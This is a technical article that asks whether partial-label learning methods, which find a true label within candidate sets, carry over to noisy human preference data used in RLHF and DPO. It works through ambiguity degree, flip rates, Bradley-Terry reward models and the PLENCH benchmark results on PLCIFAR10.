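# Do methods for finding the correct label among candidates work on noisy human feedback?

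## Candidate-label data and human preference data

Partial-label learning is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier learns from examples that each have several possible labels. Exactly one label is correct, but the data does not indicate which. For instance, a news photograph may have a caption naming Anna, Boris and Chen. A face in the photograph belongs to one of them, but the caption does not match names to faces. Since the early 2000s, researchers have developed many methods for finding the correct label in such data.

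Human preference data is used to train AI systems. Each record holds a prompt (such as "explain why the sky is blue"), two answers, and an annotator's mark on the better one. Annotators lose concentration, misread instructions and have biases, so some marks are on the wrong answer. In partial-label learning, the data instead gives several candidate labels, such as three names in a photograph's caption, and methods assume that the correct one is always among them. Both problems involve finding a correct label from imperfect data, but a preference mark selects a single answer with no guarantee that it is the right one. The question is whether methods developed for candidate labels also work on these marks, and on the ratings and demonstrations that people supply alongside them.

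### Learning from a set of candidates

Write x for the input (the face) and y for its correct label, one of q possible labels. In ordinary supervised learning the training record is the pair (x, y). In partial-label learning it is (x, S), where S is the candidate set: the labels on offer for that example. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, give the field's basic assumption as y ∈ S. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, write the same thing as a probability:

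Pr(y ∈ S) = 1

Every label outside S is therefore certainly wrong, and all the information in a candidate set comes from those exclusions. A set with one member is an ordinary label. A set that contains all q labels excludes nothing, and Lv and colleagues rule it out by definition. The aim is a classifier that gives one label to each new input. To get there, a method usually has to do some disambiguation, meaning that it works out which label in each candidate set is the correct one. (Multi-label learning is a different problem: there an example can have several labels that are all true.)

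Methods approach disambiguation in two broad ways, averaging and identification. Suppose that a half-trained classifier looks at the face and gives Anna a probability of 0.5, Boris 0.2 and Chen 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over people whom the caption does not name. The usual training loss for a label, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability: 0.69 for Anna, 1.61 for Boris, 2.30 for Chen. An averaging method takes the mean over the candidate set,

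average loss = (1/|S|) × the sum of the losses of all labels in S,

which comes to about 1.5. Training on it pushes all three names up, and the loss is smallest when each of them has a probability of one third. An identification method treats the correct label as an unknown to be guessed and trains only on the best guess. In the version of Lv and colleagues the loss is the smallest one in the set,

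minimal loss = the lowest loss of any label in S,

here 0.69, and training pushes up Anna alone.

Lv and colleagues argue that averaging can let several wrong candidates outweigh the correct one. They also argue that taking the minimum can make a wrong initial guess last until the end of training, because each further step reinforces it. *Network Cooperation with Progressive Disambiguation for Partial Label Learning* (2020) makes this second criticism of identification methods in general. Many later methods take a middle approach, giving every candidate a weight and revising the weights during training.

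Averaging can work because the correct label tends to recur across similar examples while the wrong ones change. For example, three similar faces might have the candidate sets {Anna, Boris, Chen}, {Anna, Dmitri} and {Anna, Boris}. If each name gets one vote for every set it appears in, Anna gets three votes, Boris two, and the others one each, so Anna comes first even though nobody has identified the face in any single photograph. The result also depends on whether a method averages scores or losses. In *Learning from Partial Labels*, Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) average the classifier's raw scores and then compute the loss. With a score of 2 for Anna and −1 for Boris, the average is positive, so a high enough score for Anna can make up for a low one for Boris. Averaging the two losses instead would push both scores up.

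Captioned photographs are the standard source of candidate-label data, and television is another. Cour and colleagues used screenplays of the series *Lost*. A screenplay lists the characters in a scene but does not match them to faces, so the candidate labels for each face are all the characters in the scene. The real-world datasets in *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) include the *Lost* faces, news images and recordings of bird song. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) applies partial-label learning to heart recordings with ambiguous diagnoses.

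Annotators can also produce candidate sets directly. Wang and colleagues showed paid online workers images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and let them select more than one label per image. With ten workers per image, they collected 502,190 candidate sets containing 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 labels per set. Some sets lacked the correct label. Noisy partial-label learning, the variant of the problem that allows for this, is closer to human feedback than the classical version.

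### How human feedback trains an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a hand-written measure of success with one learned from people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a good example of the full procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and to rank answers that models had produced. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. The language model first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was then trained to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

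The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36. A single mistake can make several of these comparisons wrong. For example, an annotator who puts the best of four answers last reverses three of them.

A rating scores one answer by itself. The InstructGPT contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model was trained only on their comparisons between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rating has no built-in reference point, so the annotator has to keep the scale consistent across items. A comparison has a reference point, the other answer, and is generally easier to give, but it conveys less information. Some interfaces let annotators mark two answers as "equal", which developers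 commonly treat as a 50 per cent preference for each, or "incomparable", which removes the pair from the data. People can also correct an answer, and the corrected version can then count as preferred to the original.

Little human preference data is public in its original form. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had come with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

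To turn comparisons into something that a language model can train on, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in scores counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. With equal scores the probability is 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

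loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

over all pairs. Take again the pair with a gap of 1. If the record has A as the better answer, the loss is 0.31. If the record is a flip, meaning the reverse of the correct preference, the loss is 1.31. The strength with which a record pulls on the scores equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice: 0.27 for the correct record and 0.73 for the flip. One flipped pair thus pulls about 2.7 times as hard as one correct pair, and the imbalance grows as the model becomes surer of the right order.

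The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers with high scores. Maximizing the score alone would be risky because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model (normally the policy before this stage). A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

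Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any scoring function r, the policy π that best balances score against penalty is

π(answer | prompt) = π_ref(answer | prompt) × exp(r/β) / Z(prompt)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

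r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(prompt)

Z is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

The language model serves as its own reward model. With β at 0.5, a score gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of A against B by e², about 7.4, relative to the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders more wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because the language model could degenerate without it in their experiments. On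 noisy data, however, the weighting treats a pair with a flipped label that the policy has already learned to order correctly the same as a pair it has yet to learn.

### Three kinds of label error

Where wrong labels occur in the data affects how much harm they do and whether a method can find them. An error in a preference pair reverses the preference, while an error in a candidate set is usually a wrong label included alongside the correct one. For both kinds of data, researchers distinguish errors that occur at the same rate everywhere, errors whose rate depends on the class, and errors whose rate depends on the individual example.

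A constant noise rate is the simplest and most common choice in experiments. For candidate sets, experimenters start with a dataset whose correct labels are known and add each wrong label with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, regardless of what the picture shows. For preference pairs, they reverse each preference label with a fixed probability.

With class-dependent error, a photograph of a car is more likely to get the extra label "truck" than "frog", but these probabilities are the same for every photograph of a car. A table with one probability for each pair of correct and wrong labels describes this kind of error completely. Real candidate sets are uneven in this way. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* reports that some classes in the bird-song data appear as wrong candidates more often than others.

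A preference pair belongs to one of just two classes, "first answer better" and "second answer better". In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow each class its own flip rate. They observe that swapping the two answers also swaps the label and changes only the sign of the score difference. Randomly swapping answers therefore gives both classes the same flip rate, the average of the two original rates weighted by how common each class is. For example, suppose annotators favour the first answer, and flip the label on 10 per cent of the pairs in which it is better and 30 per cent of the others. If each class makes up half of the data, random swapping gives both a flip rate of 20 per cent.

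The argument holds when the original order was random. It is weaker for another case that Nishimori and colleagues consider, an annotator who favours one model's answers over another's regardless of quality. Swapping the positions does not change which model wrote each answer, so the flips are still concentrated on the pairs in which the favoured model did worse. This bias therefore belongs with the errors that depend on the example.

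Outside the laboratory, it is probably normal for errors to depend on the example. A blurred photograph gets more wrong candidate labels than a sharp one. He, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need* that the labels people confuse tend to resemble the correct one, and *Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2021) builds its setting on the same observation. To imitate this, He, Tang and colleagues add the top tenth of a trained network's predicted labels for each image to the candidate set, so the wrong candidates are labels that a classifier scores highly.

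Preference data have example-dependent error built in, at least if "correct" means the answer with the higher score. Under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator goes against the scores 45 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.2, and only 5 per cent of the time when it is 3. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly read the formula as a description of a noisy judge. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, draw the line elsewhere. They use the formula for the preference that an annotator would record without making any mistake, and add a second layer for the mistakes. Each annotator has a reliability, the probability that the recorded label matches that hidden, noise-free one. For the pair with a gap of 1 and an annotator with reliability 0.9, the chance of a mark on A is

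0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68

A perfectly reliable annotator would produce the same 68 per cent if the gap were 0.78 instead of 1. Two annotators who want different things from an answer could also produce it. We cannot distinguish these cases by counting the marks on this pair, however many there are.

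## What makes the correct label recoverable

Methods for finding the correct label among candidates work because the candidate sets meet five conditions. The methods should also work on human feedback if it meets the same conditions, but it fits none of the five well.

| Premise | In a captioned photograph | In human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One label is correct | The face belongs to one person | Two answers can be equally good |
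| The correct label is always in the set | The caption names everyone in the picture | A mistaken mark selects only the worse answer |
| No wrong label always accompanies the correct one | Anna sometimes appears without Boris | An annotator may mark every pair of some kind as "equal" |
| Similar examples share labels | Photographs of Anna look alike | One wrong digit can turn the better answer into the worse one |
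| Only the top label matters | "Anna" is a complete answer | A reward model also needs the size of the gap |

Learning can become much harder when several labels are correct. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as proving a theorem, where a model succeeds if it gives any correct answer. They compared training on complete lists of correct answers with training on demonstrations, which show one correct answer each. Demonstrations can be harder to learn from because, unlike a candidate set, a demonstration doesn't rule out any labels. In one of their examples, either label 1 is correct for every input, along with 2 or 3 depending on the input, or labels 2 and 3 are correct for every input and label 1 never is. A single complete list shows which possibility holds, and the model can then give the same answer every time. If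 a demonstrator happens never to show label 1, both possibilities remain open, however many demonstrations there are. Answering 1 might then always be wrong, and either 2 or 3 might be wrong for a new input, with no way to determine which.

Hanneke and colleagues show that even where demonstrations are enough, the number needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the error rate and ℓ is the largest number of correct answers per input. When inputs have at most two correct answers, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations, but only about twice as many complete lists of correct answers.

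Classification can tolerate noisy labels because only the top label matters. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three classes whose correct probabilities are 5, 70 and 25 per cent. Noisy labels with frequencies of 10, 60 and 30 per cent are closer to these, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, than labels with frequencies of 25, 70 and 5 per cent. The second set is nevertheless more informative for finding the top class, because that class leads by 45 percentage points rather than 30.

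A reward model has to capture how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. Suppose that people prefer answer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and errors reduce this to 60 per cent in the data. A still ranks first, but the gap between the two answers' scores under the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If the penalty β is 0.5, the best policy then multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.25 instead of 7.4. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI-written preference labels as any departure from the human preference probability, whether or not the order changes.

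### The ambiguity degree

If Anna and Boris appear together in every photograph, no number of captions can show which face is Anna's. Cour and colleagues measure how close a dataset comes to this with the ambiguity degree:

γ = the largest value of Pr(ℓ ∈ S | x, y)

over all inputs x, correct labels y and wrong labels ℓ. At γ = 0 there are no wrong candidates, and the data is ordinary labelled data. At γ = 1 some wrong label always accompanies the correct one on some input, and nothing in the sets can separate the two. For sets of a given size, γ is lowest when the wrong candidates are spread evenly: two extra labels drawn at random from nine wrong ones give 2/9, or 0.22. A common way of making artificial candidate sets, which Wang, Wu and colleagues describe in their benchmark, is to draw with equal probability from all sets that contain the correct label, except the full set. With ten classes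 this gives 255/511, or about 0.5.

A value below 1 makes learning possible because mistakes then become visible. Suppose that a classifier gives a face the wrong name. With probability at least 1 − γ, that name is missing from the candidate set, and the mistake shows up without anyone knowing the correct name. Averaging over all examples gives the result of Cour and colleagues:

visible error ≤ true error ≤ visible error / (1 − γ)

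If 1 per cent of a classifier's predictions fall outside their candidate sets, its true error is at most 1.25 per cent when γ is 0.2, and at most 10 per cent when γ is 0.9. A few highly ambiguous examples raise the bound only slightly, since they add at most their own share of the data to it. Cour and colleagues built a method on this analysis and tested it on 16 episodes of *Lost*, where it misnamed 6 per cent of faces when there were 8 possible characters and 13 per cent when there were 32.

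Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, worked out how many examples are enough. Their learner picks the classifier with the fewest visible errors. With probability 1 − δ its true error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

(4/θε) × [d(log 4d + 2 log L + log(1/θε)) + log(1/δ) + 1], with θ = log(2/(1 + γ))

L is the number of labels, and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labellings the available classifiers can produce. The ambiguity degree γ enters only through θ, which is 0.69 at γ = 0, 0.051 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The factor in front of the bracket is therefore about 14 times as large at γ = 0.9 as with ordinary labels (γ = 0), and about 140 times as large at γ = 0.99. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

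The theorem holds only if d is finite and one of the available classifiers is always right. The second assumption is strong because it means the input determines the label. Choices under the Bradley-Terry model are partly random, so preference data can satisfy this assumption only if "correct" means the answer with the higher score.

An ambiguity degree below 1 is sufficient for recovering the correct label, but not necessary. Liu and Dietterich point out that a wrong label can accompany the correct one every time without doing harm, as long as none of the available classifiers ever confuses the two. Their learner cannot handle a classifier that makes mistakes but always predicts one of the candidate labels. For numerical targets known only to lie in an interval, *Learning from Interval Targets* (2025) gives an error bound that does not use the ambiguity degree.

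*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a different condition for labels that describe a group of inputs, such as the sum of two handwritten digits. Its basic requirement is that when all the inputs in a group have the same individual label, the group's label determines what that label is. Sums meet this requirement, since two 3s give 6 and two 4s give 8, but comparisons do not. If every answer is either good or bad, two good answers and two bad ones both produce a tie. Comparisons alone therefore cannot guarantee that a model learns which answers are good, even when annotators make no mistakes.

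### Partial labels with only two classes

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so its candidate set can only be {A}, {B} or {A, B}. If the correct label is always in the set, {A} and {B} are ordinary labels, and {A, B} carries no information about the pair. Partial-label learning with two classes is thus the same as semi-supervised learning, where some labels are missing. With three or more classes, combining different sets can help identify the correct label, as when {Anna, Boris} and {Anna, Chen} together point to Anna. This can't happen with two classes because {A, B} is the only set with more than one label.

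The ambiguity degree, γ, becomes the highest rate of missing labels for any kind of pair. If 90 per cent of labels are missing at random, γ is 0.9, and the guarantee amounts to what the remaining tenth would provide alone. Cour and colleagues call their bounds "essentially vacuous" for semi-supervised data. The unlabelled pairs can still help, but only through their similarity to labelled ones.

A flip does not fit this scheme. If A is correct and the annotator marked B, the candidate set is {B}, which omits the correct label. Widening the set to {A, B} would restore the correct label but discard the annotator's mark. Since nobody knows which marks are flips, every doubtful pair would have to be widened, leaving it unlabelled. The alternative is to allow sets that omit the correct label, as noisy partial-label learning does. Human-made candidate sets require this anyway. But with one label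 per set, noisy partial-label learning is the same as ordinary learning from partly wrong labels.

### Exclusions and votes

Candidate sets tolerate far more error than preference marks because a single set that omits a wrong label rules it out permanently. Suppose a wrong label appears in 90 per cent of the sets for similar examples. The chance that it appears in all of n independent sets is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent at n = 44. If nine wrong labels each appear 90 per cent of the time, about 65 sets are enough to exclude all nine with the same reliability.

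A single mark on a preference pair cannot rule out either answer, because annotators sometimes mark the wrong one. The correct answer therefore has to be found by majority vote over many marks on the same pair. If 40 per cent of marks are wrong, the correct answer leads by 0.2n votes on average after n marks, with a standard deviation of about 0.98√n. For the majority to be right 99 per cent of the time, the average lead must be about 2.33 standard deviations, which takes about 130 marks.

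| Rate | Sets needed to exclude a wrong label that appears at this rate | Marks needed for a reliable majority at this flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 40% | 6 | about 130 |
| 45% | 6 | about 540 |
| 50% | 7 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 44 | more marks make a wrong majority more certain |

These counts assume that errors are independent and that the correct label is the same throughout. A photo collection may well contain 44 pictures of Anna, but preference datasets usually have only one or a few marks per pair, so most of the 130 votes have to come from other pairs that a model treats as similar.

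Ruling out every label missing from any set is unsafe if the correct label can be missing. If 5 per cent of sets omit it, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 44 sets does, and this method would then discard the correct label. Counting how often each label appears still works, because the correct label appears in 95 per cent of sets and its rival in 90 per cent, but telling these rates apart with 99 per cent reliability takes about 300 sets if the two labels are included independently.

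### Scattered and concentrated errors

The correct label can get the most votes even when most labels are wrong, provided there are more than two classes and the errors are spread among them. Suppose there are ten classes and 60 per cent of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each gets less than 7 per cent of the votes while the correct class gets 40 per cent, so a few dozen votes are enough to identify it. If all the errors fall on one class, that class wins by 60 to 40.

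*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) puts the tipping point at an error rate of (c − 1)/c when errors are spread evenly among c classes. That is 50 per cent for two classes and 90 per cent for ten. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by training simple models on artificial two-class data and on images of the ten handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the error rate approached the tipping point, then dropped sharply.

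Some human labelling errors are harmless for the same reason. In one version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these uncorrected labels, using image features from a network trained without labels, and it reached 95.7 per cent accuracy. They estimate that the most likely recorded label is wrong for no more than 4 per cent of images. A preference dataset with the same error rate would be much closer to the point where the wrong label is the more likely one.

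Zhu and colleagues also proved conditions under which label errors leave the best classifier unchanged. If each input has one certain label, the correct label must remain the most frequent one for every input. If the labels are uncertain, as preferences are under the Bradley-Terry model, only evenly spread errors always leave the best classifier unchanged. For two classes, that means equal flip rates in both directions.

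Suppose that people prefer the second of two answers 55 per cent of the time, and that annotators flip 10 per cent of preferences for the first answer and 30 per cent of those for the second. The first answer then wins 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57 per cent of the time in the data, so the order is wrong even though both flip rates are well below half. If both flip rates were 20 per cent, the first answer would win 47 per cent of the time and the order would be right. This is why it is useful to randomly swap the two answers, the step that Nishimori and colleagues analyse.

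More data does not help on inputs whose most frequent label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method trained only on the noisy labels is guaranteed to beat random guessing on these inputs. With two classes, if such inputs make up a share ε of the data, the unavoidable extra error is at least ε/2. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise found a minimum error proportional to the noise level when the rate of label errors varies between examples.

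Errors can also be concentrated among similar examples. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that a trained image network behaves much as if it took a vote among the most similar training images. When they replaced 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the network gave the correct class a probability of about 73 per cent and each other class about 3 per cent, matching the shares of those labels among an image's neighbours. With 20 per cent of the labels on handwritten digits changed at random, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent. It dropped to about 80 per cent when the same number of errors was concentrated in groups of similar images, because wrong labels were the majority within those groups. An annotator who labels every poodle a cat, or annotators who share a bias about which answers are better, would produce errors of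 this kind. Oyen found that even a small amount of noise can reduce accuracy if it is concentrated near the boundary between classes.

### One formula for both kinds of data

Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, describe candidate sets and wrong labels with the same function,

P(o | x, y)

the probability of the observation o given the input x and the correct label y. In partial-label learning, o is a candidate set, and the probability is zero for every set that lacks y. In preference data, o is a single mark, which matches y with probability 1 − ρ and is a flip with probability ρ. Wang, Ning and Roth show that learning is possible if, for every wrong label y′, the difference

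P(y ∈ o | x, y) − P(y′ ∈ o | x, y)

stays above some positive number. They treat a single label as a set with one member. For candidate sets that always contain the correct label, the smallest difference is 1 − γ, so the condition is an ambiguity degree below 1. For preference marks it is 1 − 2ρ, so the condition is a flip rate below one half.

The amount of data needed does not depend on the difference alone. The difference is 0.1 for a wrong label that appears in 90 per cent of sets and 0.2 for a flip rate of 40 per cent, yet the first case needs 44 sets and the second needs 130 marks. The first case needs less data because the zeros in the function make an exclusion final. The general guarantees differ in the same way. Halving the error takes roughly twice as many examples in Liu and Dietterich's bound and roughly four times as many in the bound of Wang, Ning and Roth, which covers flips.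 Wang, Ning and Roth leave open whether a better bound exists.

Some knowledge of the function is also necessary. Suppose that 70 of 100 marks on similar pairs favour A. Either A is correct and the flip rate is about 30 per cent, or B is correct and the flip rate is about 70 per cent. The marks fit both explanations equally well, and only the assumption that most marks are right favours A. Someone who knew that the flip rate was 70 per cent could reverse every mark and learn normally, so a rate above 50 per cent prevents recovery of the correct label only when nobody knows about it.

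Comparing annotators can replace some of this knowledge. Wang, Ning and Roth consider two annotators with unknown flip rates, one of whom is known to be more reliable than the other by at least a certain margin. Suppose the more reliable annotator marks A 80 per cent of the time and the other does so 70 per cent of the time. If B were correct, their flip rates would be 80 and 70 per cent, and the more reliable annotator would have the higher flip rate, so A must be correct. The argument works only if the data records who made each mark.

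The three families of methods rely on different parts of the function. Confidence updating, which re-estimates during training how likely each candidate is to be correct, has its simplest form when

P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) if y ∈ S, and 0 otherwise

Wang, Wu and colleagues use this condition to justify one of their accuracy measures. The factor C can depend on the input and the set, but not on which candidate is correct. Labels of varying detail are an example. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat expert who writes "dog" for every breed of dog, so the set of all dog breeds is equally likely whether the picture shows a husky or a Maltese. When C is the same for every candidate, it cancels in Bayes' rule, and each candidate's probability is its share of the classifier's total for the set. Probabilities of 0.5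 for Anna, 0.2 for Boris and 0.1 for Chen become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The same calculation for a preference mark contains the flip rate ρ, which does not cancel and so has to be supplied or estimated.

Margin maximisation widens the gap between the favoured label and its strongest rival. It relies on the function's zeros, which rule out labels outside the set, when it pushes the best candidate above those labels. After a flip, the correct label is outside the set, so training widens the gap in the wrong direction. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on the predictions of an earlier one, depends least on the function's exact form. It needs the correct label to be the most frequent among similar examples, and preference marks can meet that condition if flips are scattered and make up less than half of the marks.

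## Human feedback that comes as a set of candidates

A candidate set for one pair of answers contains either a single answer or both, and a set with both excludes nothing. Some feedback has more than two possible labels, so a set can rule out some of them and still leave more than one.

| Feedback | Candidate set | What it excludes | How the exclusion can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators give one item different labels | Every label that someone chose | Labels that nobody chose | All the annotators miss the correct label |
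| An annotator calls two of five answers about equally good and better than the rest | Those two answers | The other three | The annotator skims past the best answer |
| A reviewer hesitates between two safety categories | Those two categories | All other categories | The right category is a third one, or both apply |
| An annotator marks a pair "equal" or "unsure" | Both answers | Neither answer, but perhaps a large gap between them | The annotator could not judge the answers |

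An exclusion deserves more trust if the annotator considered the excluded label. An annotator who labels a photograph "car or truck" has ruled out "frog" at a glance, but one who picks the best of nine long answers may not have read them all to the end.

Safety categories can also overlap. A threat against an ethnic group can be both hate speech and incitement to violence, so two labels are correct. A candidate set makes sense here only if the guidelines require one main category.

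"Equal" marks say little about which answer is better, but they can say something about the gap. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on graded preferences, which run from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" in each direction. The middle level means "approximately equal or unsure". Their model learns thresholds that divide the score difference s into one interval per level. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 around the middle level, its probability is

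σ(0.5 − s) − σ(−0.5 − s)

which is 24 per cent at s = 0 and 5 per cent at s = 3. A middle mark is therefore evidence against a large gap. That holds for "equal" but not for "unsure": an annotator who cannot follow either of two proofs may be unsure even though one is correct and the other worthless. An interface that offers a single button for both loses this distinction.

### A best-of-five example

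Suppose a model writes five answers, A to E, and an annotator reports that B and D are about equally good and better than the rest. The candidate set for the best answer is {B, D}. The report settles six of the ten pairs, because B and D each beat A, C and E. It leaves open the order of B and D and the three pairs among A, C and E.

Suppose a reward model currently gives answers A to E scores of 1, 2, 0, 1 and −1. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several answers, an answer's chance of being the best is proportional to e raised to its score. This gives 19 per cent for A, 52 for B, 7 for C, 19 for D and 3 for E. B and D together have 71 per cent, and training on the set raises this total and lowers the total for the other three.

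Within the set, B has a 73 per cent share and D has 27 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same figures for two answers one point apart, so the set adds no information about how B compares with D. An identification method that trained on B alone would widen a gap that the annotator considered close to zero.

If A was in fact the best answer and the annotator skimmed past it, two of the six comparisons are flips: B over A and D over A. Asking more people makes such an omission less likely. Suppose that each annotator picks one answer, independently chooses the best one 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks each of the four wrong answers equally often. Pooling all their picks gives these sets:

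| Annotators | Best answer missing from the pool | Average size of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.6 |

Pooling ten annotators' choices almost always keeps the best answer, but it usually excludes only one or two of the five answers. It also discards the vote counts. On average, the best answer gets six of the ten votes and each wrong answer gets one, so counting votes would usually identify the best answer.

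### Ten annotators per image

The candidate sets that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 show the same trade-off with real people. Workers labeled the images in 5,000 tasks of ten images each, earning one cent per task, and a limit kept them from ticking nearly every class. Wang and colleagues used the resulting 502,190 sets to build two versions of the dataset, PLCIFAR10. One pools all the labels that workers gave an image, and the other keeps only the largest set from any one worker.

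| Version | Average set size | Correct class missing |
|---|---|---|
| All workers pooled | 4.87 | 0.13% |
| Largest single set | 3.49 | 17.56% |

Even the most cautious worker for each image left out the correct class more than one time in six. Most workers ticked only one class although they could tick more, so when that class was wrong, their answer left out the correct one. Pooling the answers of ten workers helps because the pooled set contains the correct class if any of them ticked it.

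About 65 of the 50,000 images still lack the correct class after pooling. If errors were independent and equally common on every image, each worker would have to miss the correct class about half the time to leave that many. Some images were probably so confusing that nearly every worker got them wrong.

The correct label is rarely missing from older candidate-label data. Wang and colleagues list nine such datasets, covering subjects that include faces, bird song and the grammatical tagging of words. The correct label is always present in seven of them and missing from less than 1 per cent of sets in the other two. Researchers who developed methods on such data therefore had little reason to allow for a missing label.

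### Twenty-seven algorithms compared

For their PLENCH benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran 27 algorithms on these nine datasets and the two versions of PLCIFAR10. Eleven of the algorithms are fairly simple partial-label methods, and five add more elaborate training techniques. Three allow for the correct label to be missing from the candidate set. The other eight come from complementary-label learning, where each label names a class that the item does not belong to. They can be used here because every label outside a candidate set also names such a class.

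The table gives test accuracy in per cent on PLCIFAR10 for seven of the algorithms, with two standard image networks, ResNet and DenseNet.

| Algorithm | Pooled, ResNet | Largest set, ResNet | Pooled, DenseNet | Largest set, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN (simple, revises label weights) | 86.0 | 75.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| ABS-GCE (simple, averages over the set) | 74.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
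| ABLE (elaborate) | 85.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| DIRK (elaborate) | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| FREDIS (allows for a missing label) | 85.0 | 74.6 | 81.3 | 71.4 |
| ALIM (allows for a missing label) | 63.5 | 65.5 | 56.6 | 61.9 |
| PiCO+ (allows for a missing label) | 60.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 |

PRODEN, which Lv and colleagues published in 2020, matched or beat most of its successors. DIRK led by four points on the largest single sets with ResNet but fell behind PRODEN with DenseNet. ALIM and PiCO+ did badly even though Wang and colleagues gave them the true rate of missing labels. No algorithm was best in every setting, and some complementary-label methods from 2018 to 2023 were competitive on the older datasets.

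Uneven testing probably explains part of the progress that earlier papers reported. Wang and colleagues found that two papers ranked the algorithms differently despite using the same implementations, networks and datasets. They suspect that small differences in data splits, preprocessing and tuning were the cause. In PLENCH, every algorithm got 20 random configurations per data split, and the complicated designs lost much of their advantage. Some of those designs also need more time and memory.

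Artificial training data may also have made some methods look better than they are. EXP scored 10 per cent on the pooled sets, no better than guessing. Its derivation assumes that all sets containing the correct label are equally likely, and human-made sets are too uneven to fit that assumption.

### Tuning without clean labels

Most partial-label papers tune their algorithms on a validation set with correct labels, which by definition are not available in this problem. If they were available, it might be better to train on them. In a pilot experiment by Wang and colleagues, many algorithms improved more when the correctly labeled examples were used for training than when they were used for validation.

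Evaluations that use clean labels also understate how hard it is to know when to stop training. Networks eventually memorise wrong labels, and a clean validation set shows when accuracy starts to fall. On the largest single sets with ResNet, choosing the configuration and the stopping point with clean labels raised PRODEN's accuracy from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent and ALIM's from 65.5 to 70.6. Users without correct labels should expect the lower figures.

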